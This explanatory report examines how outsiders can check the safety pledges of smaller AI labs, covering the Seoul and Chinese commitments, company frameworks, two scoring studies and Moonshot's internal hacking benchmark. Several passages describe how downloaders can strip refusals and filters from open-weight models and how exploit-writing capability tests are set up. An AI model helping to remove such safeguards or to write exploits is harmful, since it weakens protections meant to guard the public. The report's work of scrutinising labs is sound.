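# How outsiders can judge the safety pledges of small and emerging AI labs

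## Small and emerging labs and the pledges they have made

AI labs are companies and institutes that train their own general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all large and American. Many others now train capable models. Those in China include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which signed its earlier pledges under its former name, Zhipu. Others include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, the internet company Naver in South Korea and the technology group G42 in Abu Dhabi. Newcomers in the United States include Magic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI.

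Many of these labs have made a safety pledge, which is a public statement of what a lab will or will not do to keep its models from causing serious harm. Nearly all of these pledges are voluntary, and they range from a sentence on a home page to a long policy document with tests and thresholds.

Small and emerging labs matter more than they used to because their models have become so good. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best freely downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest downloadable model. These are averages over a changing field, and large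 US companies also publish some downloadable models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how far small labs lag. Still, if the lags hold, an ability that worries a leading lab in spring will probably be available for download by winter, and it may well come from a developer that few outsiders have examined.

### How they differ from the largest labs

A language model's weights are the large set of numbers produced by its training. The biggest US labs keep the weights of their best models on private servers, but many smaller labs publish theirs. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it. Once someone has downloaded it, the developer cannot recall it.

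Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A lab that offers a model only through its own service can tighten its safeguards whenever it learns of a problem. If the lab publishes the model's weights, someone who downloads them can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. A lab that publishes weights therefore has to keep most of its safety promises before release.

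The labs also have business reasons to publish their model weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not the newer Claude Fable 5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that open weights let such a company use computing power that other firms have already paid for, which is especially attractive in China, where US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. A lab short of computing power loses this benefit if it withholds its weights, and anyone assessing its promise to withhold them should take that loss into account.

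Open weights do not make a lab transparent, either. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the magazine that "open weight" and "open source" are different because a developer can publish the weights without disclosing the training data or the model's history. It can also withhold information about its safety tests.

Small labs also tend to have few people working on safety, though hard numbers are scarce. One example is Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in early 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Reflection AI's staff at around 230, up from about 60. In January 2026 Reflection AI was advertising for a safety lead who, according to its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), would be responsible for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find out where it fails. The vacancy suggests that the safety team was still small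 about two years after the company was founded, though it doesn't prove that nobody was doing the work. Asking labs directly would provide better evidence. The survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, but the index covers only eight companies.

A small team may manage only a few internal tests before a launch, meaning safety or capability tests that the lab designs, runs and reports itself. Third-party evaluations, which are done by a body that neither built the model nor belongs to the lab, also take staff time, because someone at the lab has to arrange access and act on the findings.

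Several laws exempt smaller developers by applying only above a certain level of revenue or a certain amount of training computation, called a compute threshold. Where no law applies, a lab's pledge may be the only standard outsiders can hold it to.

### The Seoul commitments

The most widely signed pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed at first, including the American giants, Zhipu, Mistral, Naver, G42, Cohere, the American start-up Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. On 7 February 2025, the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added Nvidia, Magic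 and the Chinese labs MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is among them.

The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks, and it takes up five of the paragraphs:

- Signatories assess the risks of their models before deployment and across the models' whole life (I).
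- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and check how close a model is to crossing them (II).
- They explain which mitigations will keep risks below the thresholds (III).
- They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (IV).
- They keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

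The second outcome is accountability, for which paragraph VI requires signatories to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. The third is transparency. Signatories must give the public information on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs (VII) and explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in judging the risks (VIII).

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a published company policy that explains how the company tests for severe risks, what results trigger action, and what the company then does.

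The definition near the end of the document may be its most important part for a small lab. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which means highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A lab whose best model is four months behind the leading ones could argue that it has never built frontier AI, so the paragraphs on testing and thresholds have never applied to it. The wording allows this reading, but the reading is hard to reconcile with the lab's decision to sign at all, or with the framework promise, which the signatories made as organisations and with a deadline.

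Other phrases are loose too. "As appropriate" occurs four times, once to qualify the use of external evaluations. Companies don't have to inform the public where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They may also change their approach over time if they say so publicly and give reasons. Such changes happen at the largest labs too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its framework.

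### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies signed their own safety pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives an English text and the list of signatories. Most are big firms such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but the smaller model developers also signed, some under names that a foreign reader could easily miss. DeepSeek is listed as "Beijing DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax have signed both the Seoul and Chinese pledges, while DeepSeek has signed only the Chinese one. Moonshot is on neither list, so an outsider who wants to know what it has promised must start with the company's own posts and papers.

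Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the two texts soon afterwards in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly, since some of the language is identical. The likeness is uneven, though, and is weakest on the question of release.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
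|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Frontier" models only | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
| When to test | Before deployment; "as appropriate", before and during training | Before a release or an update |
| What to test for | Severe risks, measured against thresholds | Understanding, reasoning and decision-making; performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
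| Outside testers | External red-teaming among the best practices; external results considered "as appropriate" | No mention |
| Holding a model back | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No mention |
| Open weights | No clause on publishing them; only on protecting unreleased ones | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then information on how the company carries it out | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, with no named document and no date |

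The Chinese text is stricter than the Seoul text about which models companies should test and when. It has no definition of "frontier" that a company could use to exempt a model, and it calls for a new round of red-teaming even when a company only updates an existing model. But its tests focus less on severe risks, which are central to the Seoul text. Testing how reliably a model performs in healthcare or finance is useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

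The two texts differ more on release. A Seoul signatory has promised that some test results would stop a launch, at least for frontier models. A signatory of the Chinese text has promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to set out how it identifies and mitigates risks, but it could do so and still release the model whatever the tests showed. Singer suggests that the reason is economic, since Beijing wants to signal that it embraces AI and red lines might look too restrictive.

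Openness can mean publishing weights or publishing information. Only the Chinese text mentions published weights, and the "appropriate" measures it calls for could be almost anything. The Seoul text is easier to check on information because it calls for a particular document by a particular date.

The Chinese pledge arguably matters more than its wording suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced it, is a think tank under the industry ministry, which also guides the alliance that led the effort. Singer notes that an earlier self-discipline pledge from the same circle, drawn up in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may therefore treat the commitments as a preview of regulation, which would give them a reason to comply but wouldn't make the clauses more precise.

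CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety network, launched a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven commitments instead of six, and the new one concerns international cooperation. The sixth now includes a duty to assess how people might misuse frontier systems and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, which moves the text closer to the Seoul commitments. But the sixth commitment no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, as it did in the December version. The revised text still has no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back, though CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice.

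### Company frameworks and launch posts

Joint declarations leave the details to each company, so outsiders can look for them in the company's own safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve Seoul signatories with a framework in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four of the twelve are smaller labs: Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The frameworks are harder to find because their titles vary. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Magic's as an "AGI Readiness Policy" and Cohere's as a "Secure AI Frontier Model Framework".

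Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which METR describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new mitigations. The company tests its model and tightens security or safeguards if the model has crossed a threshold. METR has also drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, so labs a few months behind the frontier have little excuse for having no policy.

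Labs also make promises in launch posts, which announce a new model or a funding round. These promises are easy to overlook because the safety passage may be two sentences long and sit below the benchmark scores. But they can be more specific than any framework. When Moonshot unveiled K3, it said it planned to release the full weights by 27 July 2026, and anyone could check ten days later whether it had.

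### What the new Western labs said at their founding

Several American start-ups have signed neither declaration, so their founding statements are the natural first documents to read. Three well-funded start-ups among them differ a good deal in how much they offer.

Safe Superintelligence promises the least. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). Its goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The whole statement from Safe Superintelligence Inc. fits on one screen. The founders want to make their models more capable as fast as possible but promise that safety "always remains ahead", and they say that their business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. They name no tests or thresholds, do not commit to publishing anything, and do not explain how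 anyone would measure whether safety was ahead. The promise to have a single product, a safe superintelligence, is about the only one that outsiders could catch the company breaking, because they would see it selling anything else.

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati and others founded in February 2025 according to Contrary Research, says it plans to contribute to safety in three ways. It plans to prevent misuse of its released models while "maximizing users' freedom", share best practices for building safe systems, and speed up outside research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by sharing code, datasets and model specs. The third pledge is the most useful to outsiders, who can check whether the datasets and specs exist, although the company set no date or minimum amount.

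The first pledge has become harder to keep. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, which Scientific American classes as open-weight. The company can train such a model to refuse some requests, but it cannot control what people do with altered copies.

When Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025, it declared that the answer to AI safety was "rigorous science conducted in the open", not secrecy. *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence*, by Adhimi, gives the company's reasoning that publishing models and methods lets the wider research community evaluate risks and help reduce them. Outside researchers can run tests on open weights that no closed lab would permit, but people with worse intentions get the same access, as the company acknowledged. It said it was investing in evaluation frameworks, security research and responsible deployment standards.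 Its mission page omits these investments and discusses openness without mentioning safety tests.

A year later the company had a model to launch, and its promises became far more specific. Reflection introduced Beam in early October 2026, while final red-teaming was still under way. It planned to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights and to open-source the safety tests it had built internally, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. The weights came out on 16 October with tools for measuring how customisation changes Beam's abilities and guardrails, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. Deutscher does not say whether those tools are the promised tests, and does not mention a safety report. Readers could look for both the tests and the report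 in the release itself, a kind of check that Reflection's founding statement did not allow.

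## Turning a pledge into claims that can be checked

Most safety pledges combine several promises in one sentence, and some of those promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider should therefore split the pledge into checkable claims before looking for evidence. A checkable claim is one part of a pledge, worded so that evidence available outside the lab could show whether the lab kept it.

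Five questions help with the division:

- Whom does the promise bind? It may be the whole company, a subsidiary or one officer.
- What must they do? Publishing, testing and withholding are acts, while "prioritising" safety is an attitude.
- What triggers the duty? Usually it is a date, a release or a test result.
- How would anyone measure whether it happened?
- Who outside the lab can see the result? It could be everyone, or only customers, a regulator or a hired auditor.

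All five questions can be answered for Moonshot's plan to release the full weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. Moonshot has to publish the files by that date, and anyone can check whether they are available to download. For Safe Superintelligence's promise that safety "always remains ahead", only the first question, who is bound, can be answered.

If the pledge doesn't answer a question, the outsider should leave the answer blank. An outsider who fills in what the lab probably meant would be judging it on a promise it could fairly say it never made.

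### Four verdicts

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts: kept, broken, not yet due, or cannot be checked.

A claim counts as "kept" only if there is evidence of the promised act itself. For example, Reflection AI's claim that it would publish the weights of its Beam model counts as kept because the company published them on 16 October 2026.

A pledge counts as "broken" only if its deadline or trigger has passed without the promised act. Signatories of the Seoul commitments, for example, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not published one. The case for calling the pledge broken is strongest for Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed in May 2024. The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the official list only days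 before the deadline. The pledge also contains two claims that can get different verdicts, since a company that publishes late has missed the deadline but kept its promise to publish a framework.

"Not yet due" applies when the date has not arrived or the trigger has not occurred. A lab that promises to withhold any model able to help build a biological weapon does not have to act until it has trained such a model. Often only the lab knows whether it has, and then the verdict is "cannot be checked". If a promise has no date, a lab could remain at "not yet due" forever, so the outsider can choose a reasonable deadline, such as one year or the next major release, and state it openly.

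A verdict of "cannot be checked" is a judgment about the evidence and not an accusation. It is most useful when it comes with a note on what evidence would change it, such as an auditor's letter or a published test result.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions about the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns eight commitments into claims that can be checked. The White House obtained these commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, including smaller labs such as Cohere and Inflection, and Apple joined in July 2024.

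The commitments were loosely worded. In the seventh, for instance, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues split this commitment into four indicators, one for each promise, and all eight commitments into thirty. They took each indicator's wording from the commitment and scored it yes or no.

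The researchers also had to decide what evidence would earn a company each point, which was harder than splitting the text. A company gets the point for its trust and safety team only if it names the team and shows that the team has resources or authority. It gets the point for internal red-teaming only if it describes that work separately from external red-teaming and the work covers misuse, societal risks and national security. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator.

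The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average for this as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the researchers gave full marks by default because, as far as they know, it does not build frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero lowers the average to 17%. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that results can depend on how researchers score a promise that doesn't apply.

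Cohere's score depends on the same choice. It got 13 of the 30 points, or 43%. Four of the 13 were for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, which its main models do not produce. "Not yet due" would describe those four better. Without them Cohere has 9 points out of 26, or 35%.

The zero scores also need sorting. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little evidence, whatever the reason. Cohere got a zero on internal red-teaming because they found nothing about it. It got another on weight security because, although they found that Cohere restricts access to its cloud infrastructure, they judged this to be different from restricting access to the weights. Neither zero shows that Cohere broke a promise, so both belong under "cannot be checked".

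Public reporting is different because the companies did promise to publish. Cohere published tests for toxicity and bias but none for severe risks such as biological weapons, and it scored zero for reporting safety evaluations. That is closer to a broken pledge, but the companies promised to report only the evaluations they had conducted, and Cohere may not have conducted any for severe risks.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

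Stelling and colleagues assessed what twelve company frameworks would commit the companies to if followed, not how the companies actually behave. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has set out the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores run from 0% for no mention, through 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one, to 100%.

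Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company with the median score could triple it to 54% by adopting the best provision that any of the companies has already written for each criterion.

The table shows how the smaller labs did. Each of the first four rows counts for a quarter of the overall score.

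| | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Setting limits and thresholds | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Reducing and monitoring risks | 24% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 10% | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 18% |

G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It scored 90% for having a management committee devoted to risk, which no other company had in any developed form. It also scored 90% for promising yearly external audits and for describing what kind of attacker its security should withstand at each level of model capability. It scored only 25% for sharing test results and 0% for oversight by its board of directors.

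Magic earned credit for testing every quarter and for setting numerical values for some of its thresholds. It also takes advice from outside experts on its tests, and its board must approve any change to the benchmarks that serve as thresholds. It scored only 25% for the board approval requirement, but no company scored higher. It scored 0% for both sharing test results and having channels for staff to raise concerns.

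Naver's framework scored 90% for leaving the final decision on risky models to the board or its risk management committee, and 90% for setting a fixed testing schedule. But it scored 0% for describing how Naver protects its models from theft, and the scorers found only a few safeguards, none linked to particular risks.

Cohere is unusual because it objects to setting thresholds for some catastrophic risks. It argues in its framework that research on risks such as nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI is too immature to support them, and says it will concentrate on risks it can observe today. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere does not explain what would change its mind. They gave it 75% for ranking harms by likelihood and severity, the best score on that criterion, but 0% for having a policy of holding back development.

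They also gave Cohere only 10% for its rules on launch decisions, which seems a little harsh. Cohere's "bright line" is that a new model must show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions in its tests. The rule would not catch a danger that was already present in the previous model, or one that Cohere doesn't test for. But a model could at least fail it, and outsiders with access to both versions could run their own comparison.

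Cohere's 43% and 8% do not conflict, because they measure different things. The 43% is for evidence that Cohere had acted on promises it shared with fifteen other companies, and the 8% is for how much it had committed to in its own framework. Neither figure measures how dangerous its models are.

### Words that leave the decision to the lab

A few words can make a pledge optional. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, often in passages about the biggest decisions, such as pausing development. They scored this discretionary wording lower than firm commitments. There are several kinds of it, and they affect different questions from the list of five.

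A lab that says it "may" invite outside testers can invite none and still keep its word. "As appropriate", "where relevant" and "if deemed necessary" do impose a duty, but they let the lab decide when it applies, so outsiders cannot tell when the lab is bound to act. Adjectives such as "severe" and "acceptable" give outsiders no standard to check against unless the lab defines them. A promise to "develop" a safeguard is also weak, because almost any work on it would count as keeping the promise.

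Comparisons with competitors are harder to spot. Meta's threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" a particular kind of attack. Stelling and colleagues worry that one company's lower standards could then lead all the others to lower theirs. A clause like Meta's could also exempt a lab some months behind the frontier almost permanently, as the Seoul definition of "frontier AI" might.

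A lab can hardly break a discretionary claim, such as a statement that it may consult outside experts. It deserves credit if it then publishes the experts' report, but an outsider learns very little if no report appears. Discretionary claims should stay on the list, but the fact that none are marked "broken" is not evidence of good conduct.

Labs have reasonable grounds for some of this wording. Nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on future models, and a lab that binds itself too tightly may end up following a bad rule. These reasons don't make a flexible claim any easier to check. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can be sensible, but they point out that a lab could keep its text flexible while letting an independent auditor check what it does.

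Changes in a pledge's wording often reveal more than the wording itself. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind used to say that it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing, and now says that it "may" update them if monitoring makes this necessary. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anyone who plans to hold a lab to its pledge should therefore save a dated copy at the start.

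### Taking apart G42's promises on oversight

G42's framework is good to practise on because some of its language is unusually firm. In the passages on oversight that Stelling and colleagues quote, G42 commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". It will seek outside expert advice on its tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate". It will write internal reports on its capability tests for its Frontier AI Governance Board and executive committee "at least once every six months". In a press release, G42 named the board's four members and said it would publish a transparency report on safety.

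These promises contain at least five claims. The verdicts below rest on the wording and the press release alone.

| Claim | Trigger | Who outside can see it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 appoints a governance board | Start of the framework | Everyone | Kept |
| Outside auditors check compliance | Every year | The auditors | Cannot be checked |
| Outside experts advise on tests and safeguards | G42's own judgement | The experts, if there are any | Cannot be checked |
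| The board and executives receive test reports | Every six months | Nobody | Cannot be checked |
| G42 publishes a transparency report | None stated | Everyone | Kept once a report appears; until then, not yet due |

The second and third claims get the same verdict for different reasons. The promise of an audit is specific about what G42 will do and how often, and its only fault is that outsiders can't see whether the audit happens. G42 could fix this by naming the auditor and publishing the conclusion. The promise of expert advice isn't tied to any event that an outsider could recognise, so more disclosure could show that G42 had kept it, but never that G42 had broken it.

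SaferAI's scores reflect some of this. G42's promise of expert advice helped it score 90% on external audits, but the same promise earned only 25% on the criterion for outside scrutiny of how the company monitors its safeguards, because of the words "as deemed appropriate". The promise to audit every year scored very well, although the quoted wording does not oblige G42 to show anyone the result. The scorers judged how firm the commitment was, which is only part of what an outsider needs to know.

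Dates also make a pledge easier to check. G42 published a timetable on its website, with governance structures due in the first six months and red-teaming exercises between the sixth and twelfth months. The framework was public by March 2025, when METR (2025) linked to it in a comparison. The red-teaming was arguably not yet due in the summer of 2025, but both it and the first annual audit were due by the spring of 2026. An outsider can now write to G42 and ask who carried out the audit and when. If G42 declines to answer, the verdict remains "cannot be checked", but the refusal is worth recording.

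### How far to trust the scores

Scoring a safety document rewards good writing, so a company could rank highly by promising a great deal even if it does little of it, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of what a model can do and how it did in tests) despite committing to share evaluation results. They also note that a company gets credit for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything. They argue that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of the low scores, but it gives little reason to trust the high ones.

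The problem may be worse for smaller labs. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. These companies may have good practices that the others could copy, or they may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to follow through.

Missing documents cause the opposite error, since a lab may guard its weights carefully but publish nothing about it, perhaps because details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the companies mostly never promised to publish evidence. They reply that promises made so publicly and prominently call for public evidence, and that at least one company met each of their indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible without much harm. That is a good reason to ask labs to publish more, but a lab's failure to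 publish evidence doesn't prove that it broke its promise.

The scorers also disagreed. The two who rated the White House commitments gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 cases by discussion and published its reasons for every score. Stelling and colleagues had two further researchers review every score and also published their reasoning. An outsider should read the reasons before repeating a score, and ignore differences of a few points, such as the one between Magic and Naver.

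The independence of the assessor also matters. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then ranked it third out of twelve. SaferAI discloses its role, but a lab has an obvious advantage when it drafts its policy with the people who will later grade it. G42 also names METR as a collaborator, so praise from either organisation needs some independent support.

Finally, small labs may have good reasons to do less paperwork. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and leaves more demanding measures for later. The scoring systems make little allowance for this. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be tailored to a company's role, but they gave points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members, all far larger than Cohere, took the top six places. Stelling and colleagues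 applied the same 65 criteria to every company, and argue that higher scores are feasible because other companies already have the provisions in writing.

A small lab can reasonably promise less than a large one. If its safety team is small, it might commit to one cheap test before each release but not to an audit committee. Its size is a much weaker excuse for breaking a promise, since it knew how many people it had when it made the promise.

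## Checking the safety tests a lab runs on itself

A lab can keep a promise to test its models by running a test that outsiders learn almost nothing from. An internal test can still be good evidence, but only if the lab discloses enough for readers to interpret the score.

The most important tests for safety pledges measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. A low score on these tests deserves more suspicion than a high one, because a low score makes the lab look better and the easiest way to get one is to test badly. On an ordinary coding benchmark, a lab wants a high score, so it has a reason to get the best out of its model.

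### Six things a lab should disclose

Before treating a lab's own test as evidence, an outsider needs answers to six questions:

- How many tasks does the test have, and of what kind?
- How many attempts did the model get at each task?
- How hard did the testers try to draw out the ability?
- Which other models took the test, and were the conditions the same?
- Who ran it?
- Can anyone else rerun it?

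The number of tasks matters because a model can pass or fail a few by luck. Similar tasks add less information than their number suggests. SRE-Bench, which tests how well AI agents analyse software without seeing its source code, has 1,572 tasks, but *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they all come from 19 programs. A model that can't understand one program will probably fail most of the tasks built on it.

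A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its tries, it has about a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three tries and a 99% chance in twelve, assuming the tries are independent. Labs vary widely in how many attempts they allow. According to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, OpenAI counted success within twelve attempts on one set of hacking challenges, while Meta reported results for anywhere from one to thirty attempts. A single-attempt score understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

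Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's abilities "elicitation". It involves choosing the model's tools and prompts, and how much time and text it can use on a problem. Refusals also matter, because a model that refuses to attack a system may still be able to do it. OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 that refuse less, and Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of its Muse Spark model for chemical and biological risks. If a model's weights are open, attackers can download it and retrain it on whatever the lab left out of the training data, so the lab should try this itself and report how much of the ability comes back.

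A safety score is easier to interpret alongside other models' scores, provided that the testers took as much trouble with rival models as with their own. It also helps to know whether the people who ran the test were the ones hoping to launch the model. It is most valuable to know whether outsiders can rerun the test, because those who can don't have to take the lab's other answers on trust.

### Moonshot's hacking test

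Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training that sharpens a model's skills. The company said it had removed hacking-related data from the training corpus and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

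As evidence, Moonshot cited xdev-bench-hard, a test that it built and has not published. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the set-up, based on Moonshot's post. The problems are recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to write an exploit, an attack that makes the software run code of the attacker's choosing. According to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 字母榜, the model works in a sealed-off environment and has to retrieve a secret string. It has no strict time limit and no output limit.

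The released model scored 81.0%. An internal build without the filtering scored 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%. Moonshot also reported scores of 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. Its score rose by about 48 points, and would have risen by about 57 without the filter, so the filter removed roughly a sixth of the increase. The cut reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) is relative to a build that Moonshot never released. Moonshot's explanation, according to 字母榜, is that general coding and long debugging sessions also teach a model to hack. This is plausible, and it suggests that removing data can reduce hacking skill only to a limited extent if a lab also wants its model to excel at programming.

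Moonshot answers several of the six questions reasonably well. A reader can learn what kind of task the model faced, how many attempts it had, what limits applied and how other models did. Neither Maier nor 字母榜 mentions how many problems there were, or whether anyone retrained the released model to see if the hacking ability came back. Moonshot documents ordinary benchmarks in more detail. *Kimi K3*, its model card for the earlier model, gives the sampling settings, the software through which K3 worked on coding tasks and where rivals' scores came from.

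It's also unclear exactly how the two builds differ. Maier describes the unfiltered one as a checkpoint trained without the data removal, while 字母榜 calls it an internal version with no cybersecurity protection. If 字母榜 is right, Moonshot may also have trained the released model to refuse some tasks. Those refusals could account for part of the 9.5-point gap, and people who download the model can remove them.

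The 81% is easier to believe than the drop. Moonshot was arguing that its model was safe to release, so it had little reason to exaggerate how well the model hacks but an obvious reason to want the filter to look effective. The test used known flaws, and the model had a hint and the source code, so 字母榜 goes too far in taking the unfiltered build's 90.5% to mean that the model could break almost any security measure given enough time.

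### How many problems are in the test?

The scores can help narrow down how many problems the test had. All five are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place as percentages. If the test had fewer than 223 problems, 33.3% must be exactly one third and 85.7% must be exactly six sevenths, so the number of problems must be divisible by both 3 and 7. It could therefore be 21, 42, 63 or another multiple of 21, assuming that every problem counted equally and every model was tested on the same ones.

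The test most likely had 21 problems. If it had 42, all four scores below 100% would have to come from even numbers of solved problems, which would happen by chance only about one time in sixteen. The same percentages could also come from 7 problems with each of three attempts counted separately, but that doesn't fit Maier's account, in which a problem counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. The size is inferred from the published percentages, and Moonshot could settle the matter by stating the number.

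| Model | Score | Problems solved, if there are 21 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 21 | 85–100% |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 | 71–97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 65–95% |
| K3.1 Pro, released | 81.0% | 17 | 60–92% |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 17–55% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to show which underlying success rates fit a small number of results. They are calculated as if the 21 problems were a sample of the many similar flaws an attacker might use, which is how most readers will interpret the score.

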